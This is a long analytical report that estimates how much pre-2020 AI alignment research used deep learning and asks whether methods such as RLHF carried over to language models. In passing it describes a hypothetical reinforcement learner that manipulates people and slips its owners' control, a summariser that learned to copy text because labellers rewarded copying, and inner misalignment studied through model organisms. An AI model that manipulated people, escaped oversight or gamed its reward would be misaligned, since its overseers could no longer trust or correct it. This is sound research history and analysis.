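No cell is firm, but those marked "fair" are based on figures published at or near the time, plus a few classifications. In a "weak" cell, one wrong guess could move the share by twenty points. The 2018 limits for people include only full-time researchers, with everyone at MIRI counted as a theorist. The top of the narrow range for 2019 comes from counting each paper once per author.

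The empty cells are hard to fill with a model. A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* who remembered 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then researching catastrophic AI risk. McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high, and suggested a more realistic model in which each organisation starts with one researcher and grows linearly. For 2016, this model correctly gives MIRI about 7 researchers, but it gives DeepMind nearly 13, when the estimate at the time was 3 to 4.

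### How the money column works

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects MIRI's tax filings and lists its total expenses for every year from 2010. MIRI spent $947,787 in 2014, or 54% of the $1.75 million in Farquhar's AI Impacts post. That would leave about $0.80 million for FHI, which fits his description of an even split between the two.

If FHI spent the same in 2015 as in 2014, deep learning made up at most a third of technical spending in 2015. MIRI spent $1.65 million of the $3.28 million total, which leaves about $0.83 million for everyone else after subtracting FHI's spending. Deep learning would reach a third only if all of that money paid for deep-learning work. The true share was probably much lower, because $0.83 million would pay for almost three full-time safety researchers in industry at $300,000 each, and most of DeepMind's small team didn't arrive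 until a year later.

The higher figures for 2016 assume that all of FLI's smaller projects were technical and that industry safety staff worked the whole year. The lower figures assume that half of FLI's money went to technical projects and that industry safety staff worked three months on average. Both sets count FLI's technical projects as other machine-learning work, although some may have used deep networks. The 2016 headcount gives a higher narrow share partly because it is a year-end figure.

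MIRI spent $2.12 million in 2017, about a fifth of the $10.5 million that Farquhar forecast for the field. If all the other money had gone to machine learning, the broad share would have been 80%, but some of that money went to strategy and outreach. A spending estimate for 2018 would have to be based on the headcount. MIRI spent $3.66 million that year and had about 14 researchers, or $261,000 per researcher. This is close to the assumed cost of an industry researcher, so the share of spending would be nearly the same as the share of people.

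MIRI spent $16.2 million over the six years, somewhat more than the $13.8 million it would have had if other donors had only matched Open Philanthropy's grants. Machine learning received $16.8 million in Open Philanthropy grants, excluding the one to OpenAI, and a DeepMind team of three or four people cost about $3.2 million from 2017 to 2019. These figures put the broad share at 55% and the narrow share between 15% and 36%. Adding ten OpenAI safety researchers for three years, at a cost of $9 million, raises the broad share to 64% and the narrow share to between 32% and 49%.

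These totals have errors in both directions. They leave out Google Brain and FLI's academic projects, which would raise the broad share, but they include machine-learning grants that recipients spent partly after 2019. They also count all of MIRI's spending as agent theory, including its engineers' pay. One of those engineers, Edward Kmett, was MIRI's highest-paid employee in 2019, according to ProPublica.

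### What moved the balance

Technical work grew first in theory. According to Timelines Wiki, the focus shifted from forecasting towards technical research in 2014, when the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum opened. MIRI's spending rose by 74% the following year. MIRI's agenda at the time put little emphasis on deep learning, as Farquhar noted, so neither change added much machine-learning research.

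OpenAI opened at the end of 2015, and the balance changed in 2016. That year, CHAI started, Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gave MIRI a second agenda.

If MIRI's budget is a guide, agent theory grew throughout the period. MIRI's spending rose every year, and in 2019 it was over six times what it had been in 2014. MIRI's share fell because other groups grew faster. In February 2017, Farquhar still called MIRI's technical agenda the largest coherent research project in the field. He thought the field needed more senior researchers from mainstream AI to take up agendas such as the one in *Concrete Problems*.

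### Christiano's argument for prosaic alignment

On November 19, 2016, Paul Christiano published the best-known argument for changing the field's priorities. He argued that aligning prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built without any new insight into intelligence, should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. The argument doesn't require confidence that deep learning would lead to AGI.

He wrote that learning algorithms with plenty of computing power and data had done surprisingly well over the previous 30 years, often better than methods that required an understanding of how to think. He knew of no convincing argument that this progress would stop short of AGI, and put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%.

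Christiano next argued that such a system would be dangerous by default. Developers would probably train it by reinforcement learning, which works when they can specify an easily measured reward, such as profit. He imagined a reinforcement learner running an automated company for profit. While the system was weak, the company's shareholders and the law could keep it in check. As it improved, it could influence governments or manipulate people, and its owners would have no ready way to make it act in their interests. They could limit what it was allowed to do, but a competitor who accepted fewer limits would gain an advantage.

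Alex Turner later questioned this step, arguing that rewards shape how a system thinks but need not become its goal. Christiano accepted that a trained system might not want reward, but replied that nobody yet knew how to choose rewards that would produce a system that does what people want.

The third step explains why researchers shouldn't wait. If AGI will need no new ideas about intelligence, building it won't supply the ideas that alignment lacks. Researchers would learn details, such as which network design worked best, and having the system might make their work several times faster. But the existing alignment proposals didn't depend much on those details. They were held back because nobody knew how to turn them into code.

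Christiano also put a limit on how much effort researchers could waste by starting early. Suppose the right approach depends entirely on some unknown detail, and the most likely possibility has probability p. If researchers bet on that possibility now, knowing the answer in advance would speed up their work by a factor of at most 1/p. With p = 25%, for example, work done before the answer is known is worth at least a quarter as much as work done afterward, which is a real loss but far from a reason to do nothing.

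Fourth, he guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years, because few people will have worked on the problem by then. AGI is also most likely to be prosaic if it arrives early. To simplify, suppose prosaic AGI has a 10% chance and would arrive early, while every other kind would arrive late. Weighting the early case by ten gives 10 × 0.1 = 1 for prosaic AGI and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for everything else. Prosaic AGI would then deserve slightly more than half of the effort.

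The work would also keep some of its value if Christiano was wrong about prosaic AGI. Any AGI people built would probably use many of the same techniques, and he thought researchers made better progress with a concrete model to study.

Some of MIRI's researchers objected because they believed that nobody could align prosaic AGI, and that safety first required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that claims of impossibility are hard to establish, since proving one means ruling out every approach that anyone might try. If the problem was impossible, he thought it was important to find that out and show it clearly, because strong evidence, unlike a vague suspicion, might persuade AI researchers to change course or coordinate.

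Richard Ngo, in *What just happened?*, finds a gap in this reply. Christiano treated understanding intelligence as an alternative to prosaic alignment, a way to build a different, safer AI from scratch. He didn't consider that someone might use a theory of intelligence to align a neural network built without one. If that is possible, Christiano's argument supports working on alignment for neural networks but doesn't show that agent theory is the wrong way to do it.

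It is hard to know how many people the argument influenced. It can't explain the first wave of hiring, since Farquhar's headcount for industry describes the field only six weeks later. It also didn't persuade everyone inside the companies. Ngo recalls that in 2019 Jan Leike told DeepMind's safety team that AGI might be about six years away, based on similar intuitions about scaling. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody else at DeepMind had much sympathy for this view, except Shane Legg, one of its founders. So researchers could work on deep networks without expecting larger ones to become AGI soon.

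### Why the total differs from the average of the years

To find the share for the whole period, one has to give each year a weight equal to the amount of work done in it:

S = Σ(effort in year t × share in year t) / Σ(effort in year t)

The following example uses Farquhar's spending totals. The shares are assumed, and serve only to show how the formula works.

| Year | Total spending | Assumed deep-learning share | Deep-learning spending |
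|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | 0% | $0 |
| 2015 | $3.28m | 10% | $0.33m |
| 2016 | $6.56m | 40% | $2.62m |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.50m | 50% | $5.25m |
| **Total** | **$22.09m** | | **$8.20m** |

Weighted by effort, deep learning's share is 8.20 / 22.09, or about 37%. The plain average of the four shares is 25%. The difference equals the covariance of effort and share, divided by the average effort. This difference is zero if the field stays the same size, and positive if the field grows while deep learning's share rises, which is roughly what happened.

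Farquhar's totals include strategy work, so they are imperfect weights for a share of technical research. In 2016 strategy budgets grew by only about 20% while total spending doubled, so excluding strategy would probably give the later years even more weight and raise the result a little.

### What happens when the dates change

Critics who talk about "early" alignment research seldom say when that period ended. Even with the same assumed shares, the answer depends heavily on which years are included. For the years before 2014, the last two rows add only MIRI's spending and count all of it as agent theory.

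| Years counted | Weighted share |
|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | 7% |
| 2014–2016 | 25% |
| 2014–2017 | 37% |
| 2010–2017 | 32% |
| 2000–2017 | At least 27% |

The real figures for the years before 2016 support the same conclusion. MIRI spent $2.60 million in 2014 and 2015 together. Spending outside MIRI and FHI was $0.83 million, so deep learning received at most that much. The narrow share was therefore at most 24%, and probably well under 10%. The description of the field as mathematicians and philosophers is accurate if the cut-off is 2016 rather than 2020.

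Adding MIRI's first fourteen years has a smaller effect, because the institute was tiny for most of them. It spent $3.62 million from 2010 to 2013, compared with $6.05 million in 2019 alone. A rough upper limit for the ten years before 2010 is $5 million, based on total expenses of around $500,000 a year, which the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) recorded in notes of a conversation with the institute. Actual spending was surely lower, since *SIAI* (2011), a donor's review of the institute's tax filings, found that large donations began only in 2006.

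The early years therefore add at most $8.6 million to agent theory. Adding the full amount to the money estimate for the whole period lowers the broad share from 55–64% to 45–54% and the narrow share from 15–49% to 12–41%.

Much of that $8.6 million did not go to agent theory. According to Timelines Wiki, the institute's official mission until 2006 was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. Its later spending included a public conference, the Singularity Summit. Most of the papers and talks that *SIAI* lists for 2009 are about forecasting, arms control or machine ethics. One of the few clear cases of agent theory is Peter de Blanc's paper on whether expected utility converges for a universal artificial intelligence.

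However, spending figures understate how many people were involved in the early years. The visiting fellows' programme cost about $15,000 a month, and GiveWell noted that most fellows received only room and board. Counting hours instead of dollars would give these years more weight, but nobody recorded the hours.

### The best range

If 2018 and 2019 each had as much work as Farquhar forecast for 2017, then 2017 through 2019 make up 73% of the total, and 2014 and 2015 together make up less than 12%.

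Most of the evidence for 2017 to 2019 fits a narrow share of 20% to 50% and a broad share of 50% to 75%. Combining these with the widest ranges in the table for 2014 to 2016 gives a narrow share of 16% to 47% and a broad share of 42% to 69% for the whole period. If the field was larger in 2018 and 2019 than in 2017, as the headcounts suggest, both ranges are a few points higher.

The best ranges are therefore about 15% to 50% for deep learning and 40% to 75% for machine learning of all kinds. Reasonable single guesses are 30% and 60%, which would leave 40% for agent theory and 30% for machine-learning work that didn't depend on deep networks. The ranges are judgements based on incomplete data, so they have no stated probability of being right. The machine-learning share could exceed 75% if most of MIRI's engineers were counted as machine-learning researchers, or if all of Open Philanthropy's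 grant to OpenAI were counted as alignment work.

Better records from the research organizations would narrow the ranges most. DeepMind and OpenAI could list who worked on safety each year from 2016 to 2019 and what they worked on. MIRI could say how it divided its staff between agent foundations and the private programme, and how much research it left unpublished.

Even if the 24 items in the 2019 sample were a random draw, a 95% confidence interval for the broad share would run from about 39% to 78%. Riedel and Deibel published their whole database as a spreadsheet, so anyone could sort its technical papers by method and replace the sample with a nearly complete count for 2016 to 2019. The database's gaps for 2014 and 2015 would hardly change the total, because those years contribute so little to it.

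## Did the early deep-learning work carry over to language models?

The estimate that 15% to 50% of alignment research before 2020 was deep-learning work includes work on every kind of deep network. Most of those networks played video games, moved simulated robots or recognised images. Language models, which learn by predicting text, later came to matter most, and a method that works on a game-playing network may be useless for them. A critic could therefore argue that much of the machine-learning work also studied the wrong systems.

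### RLHF, from backflips to chatbots

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody can write one down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over sensor readings, and a robot could score well on a rough formula without making an egg anyone wanted. But people can recognize a good scrambled egg, so the team tried to learn the reward from human judgements.

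They trained two networks at once. The policy chose the agent's actions, and the reward model predicted how much a person would like what the agent was doing at each moment. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. Let R₁ be the total predicted reward over the first clip and R₂ the total over the second. The reward model's probability that the person prefers the first is

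P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, for example, the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip is 73%. The training loss is −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the clip the person picked, so it is 0.31 if they pick the first and 1.31 if they pick the second. A surprising choice therefore changes the weights more than an expected one. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other.

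The policy then learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the predicted rewards in place of real ones. People compared clips of its new behaviour, and the cycle repeated. The team used several reward models and asked people mainly about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most.

This took surprisingly little human effort. With 700 human comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. On Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro the agent beat one trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward formula, using 900 comparisons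 made in under an hour.

The feedback had to continue throughout training. When the team collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

Alignment researchers adopted the existing idea of learning from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier work, including a closely related method that relied on hand-coded features and handled only small problems. They claim scaling up to deep networks as their own contribution. They also write that their method could be seen as an instance of the cooperative game between human and robot, the toy-world framework from CHAI. This links the middle bin to RLHF only loosely, because the algorithm does not depend on the theorems about that game.

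Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. It used a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (adjustable weights). The model had four tasks: continuing a passage from a book cheerfully, continuing one with vivid description, summarising Reddit posts, and summarising news articles. For each prompt, a person picked the best of four outputs.

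A model trained only to please the reward model can drift into incoherent text that happens to score well. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r is the reward model's score. The new model assigns the response a probability of π(y | x), the original model assigned it ρ(y | x), and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a response has become twice as likely as before, the penalty is β log 2.

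The style tasks needed only 5,000 comparisons. After that, people preferred the new model's text to the original's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Summarization took 60,000 comparisons. People preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles, but the model was mostly copying. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. People slightly preferred an even cruder method to the model's summaries, which was to take the first three sentences of the text.

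Ziegler and colleagues had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate and copying is quick to spot, so the researchers suspected that some labellers just checked for copying. The model learned what the labellers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. Alignment researchers had described this problem for years using imaginary robots, and this was an example of it in a language model.

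In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then applied RLHF to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors labelled the data. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that people had written, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked the model's answers to another 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the model against that reward model.

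People preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT included information that wasn't there 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's original training.

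InstructGPT was not safe in any strong sense. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps its greatest limitation is that it follows harmful instructions. When instructed to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The "human preferences" it was trained on were those of a small group of contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

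InstructGPT descends directly from the 2017 experiments. Christiano and Leike co-wrote the papers on both, and Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT's procedure follows the one from 2019. Ngo's history, *What just happened?*, traces ChatGPT to InstructGPT's techniques and to WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that could search the internet and used RLHF to answer questions.

### How much RLHF mattered, and what became of it

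Christiano has since played down RLHF's part in ChatGPT's success. *What just happened?* quotes his view that the effect would have been very similar with supervised learning on good dialogues, in which a model only imitates examples. Ngo disagrees, and cites the small InstructGPT's win over a model a hundred times larger, which he describes as trained on such examples. But that comparison was with the original GPT-3, which had no such training. The relevant figure is a different one in the same paper. InstructGPT beat a model trained only on the examples about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning clearly improved the answers, though nobody can tell from this whether a chatbot without it would have been good enough to become popular. (Ngo also holds that RLHF sped up AI progress, which is a complaint about harm and not about waste.)

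Later methods still trained on human comparisons but changed the algorithm. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a way to train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In its experiments, the method controlled the sentiment of text better than standard RLHF and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls alignment to human preferences the dominant practice, though it objects to the whole approach.

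In 2025 and 2026, learning from preferences was still a normal stage of training a chatbot, but only one of several. Developers also replaced some human labellers with AI systems that judged answers, and they used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. RLHF therefore no longer accounts for most of what reinforcement learning does in these systems, and it has never been a full solution to alignment.

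One of the researchers who developed RLHF later recalled expecting by 2017 that it would work well on language models, though they hadn't said so clearly in public. In 2018 and 2019, the same researcher mainly pictured something closer to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, with reinforcement learning using most of the computing power. For InstructGPT, nearly all of the computing power went into predicting text instead. So even people who expected deep learning to matter were partly wrong about which kind would. Their method carried over because it needed only outputs that people could compare, whether backflips or paragraphs.

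### Interpretability, debate and amplification

The goal of interpretability research carried over to language models more than its methods did. Its best-known results before 2020 came from image classifiers. Researchers could generate a picture that strongly activated one unit of the network and see that the unit responded to, say, curves or dogs' heads. That technique is hard to apply to text, so researchers had to find new ones. Chris Olah, who did much of the early work on images, went on to lead interpretability research at Anthropic. By 2025 researchers there could identify many recognisable concepts in a language model's internal activity and trace some of the steps between them. These explanations were incomplete, and interpretability was still used mainly to study and check models, whereas companies used RLHF in training them.

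Debate and iterated amplification, the two plans for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge, depend on language. But the early experiments used handwritten digits and artificial puzzles, and hardly any language.

Ngo thinks the merits of these plans had little to do with the engineering their inventors went on to do, which was mostly RLHF. That seems slightly too harsh. Ziegler and colleagues, who included the inventors of both methods, gave the plans as one reason for moving to language, because a system needs words to explain itself to its supervisor. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues still called RLHF a building block for these plans. They pointed to a project from the previous year that used RLHF to summarise whole books, a task whose results a person can't easily check.

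Neither debate nor amplification had become a standard training step by 2026, though researchers continued to test debate with language models and to study when an honest debater should win. Amplification lost some of its urgency because language models could solve many hard problems by writing out their reasoning as one long text, called a chain of thought, without dividing the work among copies. Few people had expected this. The researcher who had pictured something like AlphaZero said that overestimating the importance of splitting up tasks had been another mistake.

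### What happened to the toy worlds

Research in small simulated worlds carried over less well. One example is a CHAI project described in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019). In it, a woman called Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase on the way. The robot has to infer from the vase being unbroken that she cares about it.

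To turn this into an algorithm, the team described each state s of the room by a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases or whether someone is standing on the carpet. Alice's reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the robot has to find the weights θ. It assumes that she usually, but not always, picks actions that lead to higher reward. For any θ, it can then work out how likely she was to leave the room in the state s₀ that it now observes:

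p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ),

where the sum runs over every possible history that ends in s₀. The robot chooses the θ that makes this probability highest, and adds the resulting reward to the one that Alice specified.

This method did better than side-effect penalties, a rival approach that discourages an agent from changing its surroundings or closing off future options. In one test, a toy train would stop unless someone gave it a new battery. The penalties counted using a battery as damage, so when Alice's instruction mentioned only the door, a robot using them let the train stop. The robot using the new method saw that one battery had already gone and the train was still running, inferred that Alice wanted it to run, and put in another. In another test, the robot had no instructions, but it saw apples in a basket and started picking more. But if the vase stood somewhere Alice would never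 have walked, the robot learned nothing from finding it intact, and broke it.

Shah and colleagues admitted that they made unrealistic assumptions. Someone had to write the features by hand, and the robot had to know exactly how its world worked. Their method also added up every possible history, which is feasible only when the world is tiny. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, removed some of these limits by training models to work backwards from the present state. Their agent could copy a skill in a physics simulator after seeing a single state from someone performing it. The toy-world method could therefore be extended to more complex tasks, but this work applied it to simulated robots, not language models.

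A commenter in a later LessWrong discussion chose the blog post about this project, *Learning Preferences by Looking at the World*, as representative of alignment writing before 2020. The commenter argued that if someone built a robot between 2024 and 2029 that cleaned a room well, broke nothing and let its owner switch it off, a large part of the problem described in the post would be solved, and alignment researchers should say so. The commenter accused the field of failing to update its beliefs, but did not call the research wasted. The example also supports the critics, though, because if a language model already knows from its training text that people don't want their vases broken, nobody needs an algorithm that infers this from the state of the room.

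Others in the discussion did not accept the post as evidence of what the field considered hard. One pointed out that Abram Demski, at MIRI, had warned at the time about safety research that stops today's systems from breaking vases but fails for very intelligent ones. Another said that papers and posts for machine-learning readers often left out their real motive, because a reviewer might reject a paper for mentioning AGI. The post's topic was also uncommon. Only two of the 24 items in the 2019 sample, this project and Turner's, were about avoiding unwanted side effects, while ten were agent theory.

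The idea behind the vase project has held up better than its algorithm. Shah and colleagues wanted a machine to infer what people forget to say from evidence they had already left behind. Training on text does roughly this, using billions of sentences instead of one tidy room. But the two approaches share almost no techniques, and neither clearly contributed to the other's success.

Side-effect penalties transferred even less. Some versions compare the states an agent can still reach with those it could have reached by doing nothing. That is easy to compute on a small grid, but a conversation has no manageable list of states. The problem of safe exploration, which is how to stop a learner from making disastrous mistakes while it learns, hardly came up for several years because a chatbot's bad answers in training go to a reward model and harm nobody.

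The problems of side effects and exploration came up again once companies trained language models to run code and operate other software, where one wrong command can delete somebody's files. The early researchers were right that these problems would matter, at least for systems that act. Their methods have been much less useful than their list of problems. Developers instead rely mostly on restricted test environments, limits on what an agent may do without permission, and further training on examples and feedback.

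### How much of the work used language models

Ouyang and colleagues describe earlier alignment research as "rather abstract", a description that covers more than MIRI's work. Their examples are a theoretical agenda, experiments in small artificial domains, and language models trained on public datasets. The small-domain experiments are the gridworlds and the amplification puzzles, both of which count as deep-learning work in this report. The language-model work includes the 2019 experiments with GPT-2.

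The samples used earlier suggest the same. Three of the eight works used to test the bins were deep learning, and none of those three trained a model on ordinary language. In the 2019 sample, five papers were clearly deep learning and four could go under either machine-learning heading, but none of these nine trained a model on ordinary language either. However, the reviewer behind that sample left out OpenAI's technical papers, including the GPT-2 paper. The table adds the GPT-2 paper, for a total of 25 items.

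| Test | Items that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, including unclear cases | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| Deep learning, clear cases only | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| Method or question later studied in language models | 3–4 of 25 | 12–16% |
| Trained a language model | 1 of 25 | 4% |

The third row is a matter of judgement. It includes the GPT-2 paper, the debate experiments and the analysis of mesa-optimisers, since researchers now ask whether language models could have goals that differ from what they were trained for. Ought's set of proposals for amplification could be a fourth. The other papers may have influenced later work in ways that are harder to see.

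On these figures, between a tenth and a sixth of deep-learning papers in 2019 used language models. If the same was true of the whole period, counting only papers that used language models would reduce the best guess for the narrow share from 30% to between 3% and 5%. Using the full range for the narrow share gives about 2% to 8%.

These numbers rest on a single paper, so they show only that the share was small. Counting authors instead of papers raises the 2019 figure from 4% to 9%, because the GPT-2 paper had eight authors. If the review had missed five such papers instead of one, the figure would be 17%. The error for earlier years probably goes the other way. Alignment researchers had few capable language models to study before GPT-2 came out in 2019.

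For the same reason, a low share of work on language models is not in itself evidence of bad judgement. In the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, the networks only controlled robots and played Atari games, but the paper's method had a more direct effect on how companies later trained chatbots than any other work on deep networks in this period.

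## Does "largely wasted" survive the count?

The share of deep-learning work cannot settle whether most early alignment research was wasted. A critic also has to say how much of that work came to nothing, and how much of everything else did. Let s be the narrow share. Let w_D be the wasted fraction of the deep-learning work, meaning work that nobody later used or would have missed, and let w_T be the wasted fraction of the rest. The wasted fraction of the whole is then

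W = (1 − s) × w_T + s × w_D.

Suppose w_T is 0.9 and w_D is 0.3. Then W = 0.9 − 0.6s, which is above one half only if s is below two-thirds. If w_D is 0.6 instead, W = 0.9 − 0.3s, which is above one half for every s, since even a field that did only deep learning would have wasted 60% of its effort. In general, if w_T is above one half and w_D is below it, most of the work was wasted when s is less than (w_T − 0.5) / (w_T − w_D).

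The estimated narrow share of 15% to 50% is below two-thirds, so with w_T at 0.9 and w_D at 0.3 the critics are right, and the field wasted 60% to 81% of its effort. But this w_T covers both theorems about ideal agents and machine learning that didn't need deep networks, and the two may have failed at different rates. With the best guesses of 40% for agent theory, 30% for other machine-learning work and 30% for deep learning,

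W = 0.4 × w_A + 0.3 × w_M + 0.3 × w_D,

where w_A and w_M are the wasted fractions of agent theory and other machine-learning work. The fractions in this table are invented.

| Assumption | w_A | w_M | w_D | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only agent theory mostly failed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 54% |
| Agent theory and toy worlds mostly failed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 72% |
| Half of everything outside deep learning failed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 44% |
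| Deep learning failed most | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 62% |

Agent theory contributes 36 of W's 54 percentage points. W can easily exceed one half, because that requires only about 23% of the machine-learning work to have failed too, and few research fields have a lower failure rate. But the critics' usual explanation, that researchers studied the wrong kind of AI, is probably not enough by itself. With w_A at 0.9, agent theory would have to make up at least 56% of the field, which is near the 60% upper end of the estimates.

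### What agent theory returned

In his 2023 defence of mathematical work, David Manheim says that many machine-learning safety projects investigate problems that foundational research identified years earlier, and that this research at least partly informed those projects. He also points out that the arguments from foundational research reached policy discussions, through Bostrom's book and later inside the AI companies.

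The best example is probably inner misalignment, the mismatch between a network's own goal and its training objective that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. Researchers have since built "model organisms", networks deliberately trained to show such failures, to find out how little it takes to produce them. The 2019 paper only narrowly counts as deep-learning work here. Crediting agent theory with the idea would lower w_A but also raise w_D, because the same success can't count in full for both. Neither number would change much, because one paper is a small part of a field's work over several years.

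Most of Manheim's other arguments are about the future. He thinks advanced AI may take longer to arrive than many people expect, which would give theory time to mature. He also thinks methods that work on systems about as capable as people may fail on far more capable ones. He doubts that theorists take resources from anyone else, because many of them are better suited to mathematics than to training networks. These are reasons to do more theory in 2023, but they don't show that the theory of 2015 was useful. They still bear on whether it was "wasted", because people can first use a theorem decades after its proof.

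Ngo holds this view most firmly. In the comments on *What just happened?*, he says that agent foundations is going great and that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, among others, are making very important progress. He adds that a field often takes decades to recognise a breakthrough. When a sceptic suggested in another discussion that intelligence might be too complicated for a simple theory like those in physics, Ngo asked whether anyone before Newton would have expected physics to have one. That is a fair warning against dismissing the work early, but supporters of a failed research programme could make the same argument for decades.

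The evidence against agent theory comes partly from people who liked it. The early contributor behind the result on cooperating programs sees little connection to today's AI, dislikes overselling the subject, and leaves it to others to decide whether it deserves money or prestige. MIRI's private research also counts against agent theory for now, since outsiders can't use results they have never seen. MIRI hired its engineers for a research push that began in 2017, and announced at the end of 2020 that the push had largely failed.

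A value of w_A between 0.7 and 0.95 seems reasonable. This is a judgement about effort so far, and a single important application could show it to be badly wrong.

### Ngo's case against the deep-learning work

The 2019 sample gives a rough estimate of w_D. Including the GPT-2 paper, three of the six clear deep-learning items introduced a method or question that researchers later studied in language models. With the unclear cases included, the count is three or four out of ten. If the other items left nothing useful behind, w_D is between 0.5 and 0.7. Hardly any methods from the toy worlds carried over to language models, so 0.8 is plausible for w_M. Combined with the range for agent theory, these figures put W between 67% and 83%. The sample is tiny, and carrying over to language models is a strict test of usefulness, but the opening example's value of 0.3 for w_D now looks too low.

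By this test, RLHF is the field's clearest success. Alignment researchers had planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities (what AI systems can do, whether or not it is what people want), but Ngo argues that RLHF and the work around it mostly advanced capabilities.

He starts with the gap between plans such as debate and amplification and the engineering that Christiano, Leike and Geoffrey Irving, the lead inventor of debate, later did. *What just happened?* says that the step after RLHF more or less never came, and that their papers were hard to distinguish from the work of "a prescient capabilities-maximizer". For example, Christiano's theory relied heavily on the safety of systems that only imitate people, but the papers added reinforcement learning because it performed better.

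Ngo describes what these researchers and their colleagues did next. Dario Amodei pushed OpenAI to scale up its language models to GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly on the grounds that alignment research needed stronger models. Ngo believes Christiano opposed this internally and Irving supported it. Several alignment researchers joined the WebGPT project because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. A team member later described ChatGPT to Ngo as WebGPT without the web. Irving moved to DeepMind, where he helped start Gopher, its first large language model, and led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had thought RLHF was too easy to work, but concluded that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

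When ChatGPT came out, it drew many billions of dollars into AI. If this made the world less safe, the research behind it was worse than useless, and the waste formula can't represent that because no more than 100% of the work can be wasted. A better formula uses the average value of a unit of effort, which can be negative:

V = (1 − s) × v_T + s × v_D.

Suppose the work outside deep learning was useless but harmless, so v_T = 0, and each unit of deep-learning work did one unit of harm, so v_D = −1. Then V is −0.15 if the narrow share is 15%, and −0.5 if it is 50%. On these assumptions, a larger share of deep-learning work makes the early field's record worse, so finding more of it would not help defend the field.

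Much of Ngo's story takes place after 2019, however, including GPT-3, WebGPT, InstructGPT, Gopher and Sparrow. The earlier part covers the first RLHF experiments, the fine-tuning of GPT-2, and GPT-2 itself, which was not alignment research in the sense used here. The early field supplied a method and some of the people, but these had the effects Ngo describes only after other choices followed. He also says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He is more confident that nobody should entrust great power to people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend.

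### Christiano's defence and the replies

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stands by his reasons for working on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, though he doesn't think such research is automatically good. He argues that the engineering experience will help people carry out later alignment proposals, even ones that look nothing like RLHF. He describes the alternative as a community that avoids any problem whose solution would make AI more useful, and perhaps avoids engineering altogether, so that it might one day have a good plan but nobody who knew how to implement it.

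Christiano also thinks that holding back RLHF could have made progress more dangerous by creating an overhang, a gap between what AI could do and what people have got it to do. Without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they noticed.

Ngo answers that this argument can excuse speeding up almost anything, because each person assumes that some other bottleneck will hold AI back later, while colleagues find reasons to remove that bottleneck too. A commenter replied that Ngo had misread the argument, which is about how long AI stays at each level of capability, not when it gets there. For example, AI might go from nearly dangerous to dangerous during 2031 without RLHF, but over 2028 and 2029 with it. Dangerous AI would then arrive two years earlier, but researchers would have two years instead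 of one to study systems that closely resemble it. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much more they would learn from such systems than from weaker ones, which nobody has measured.

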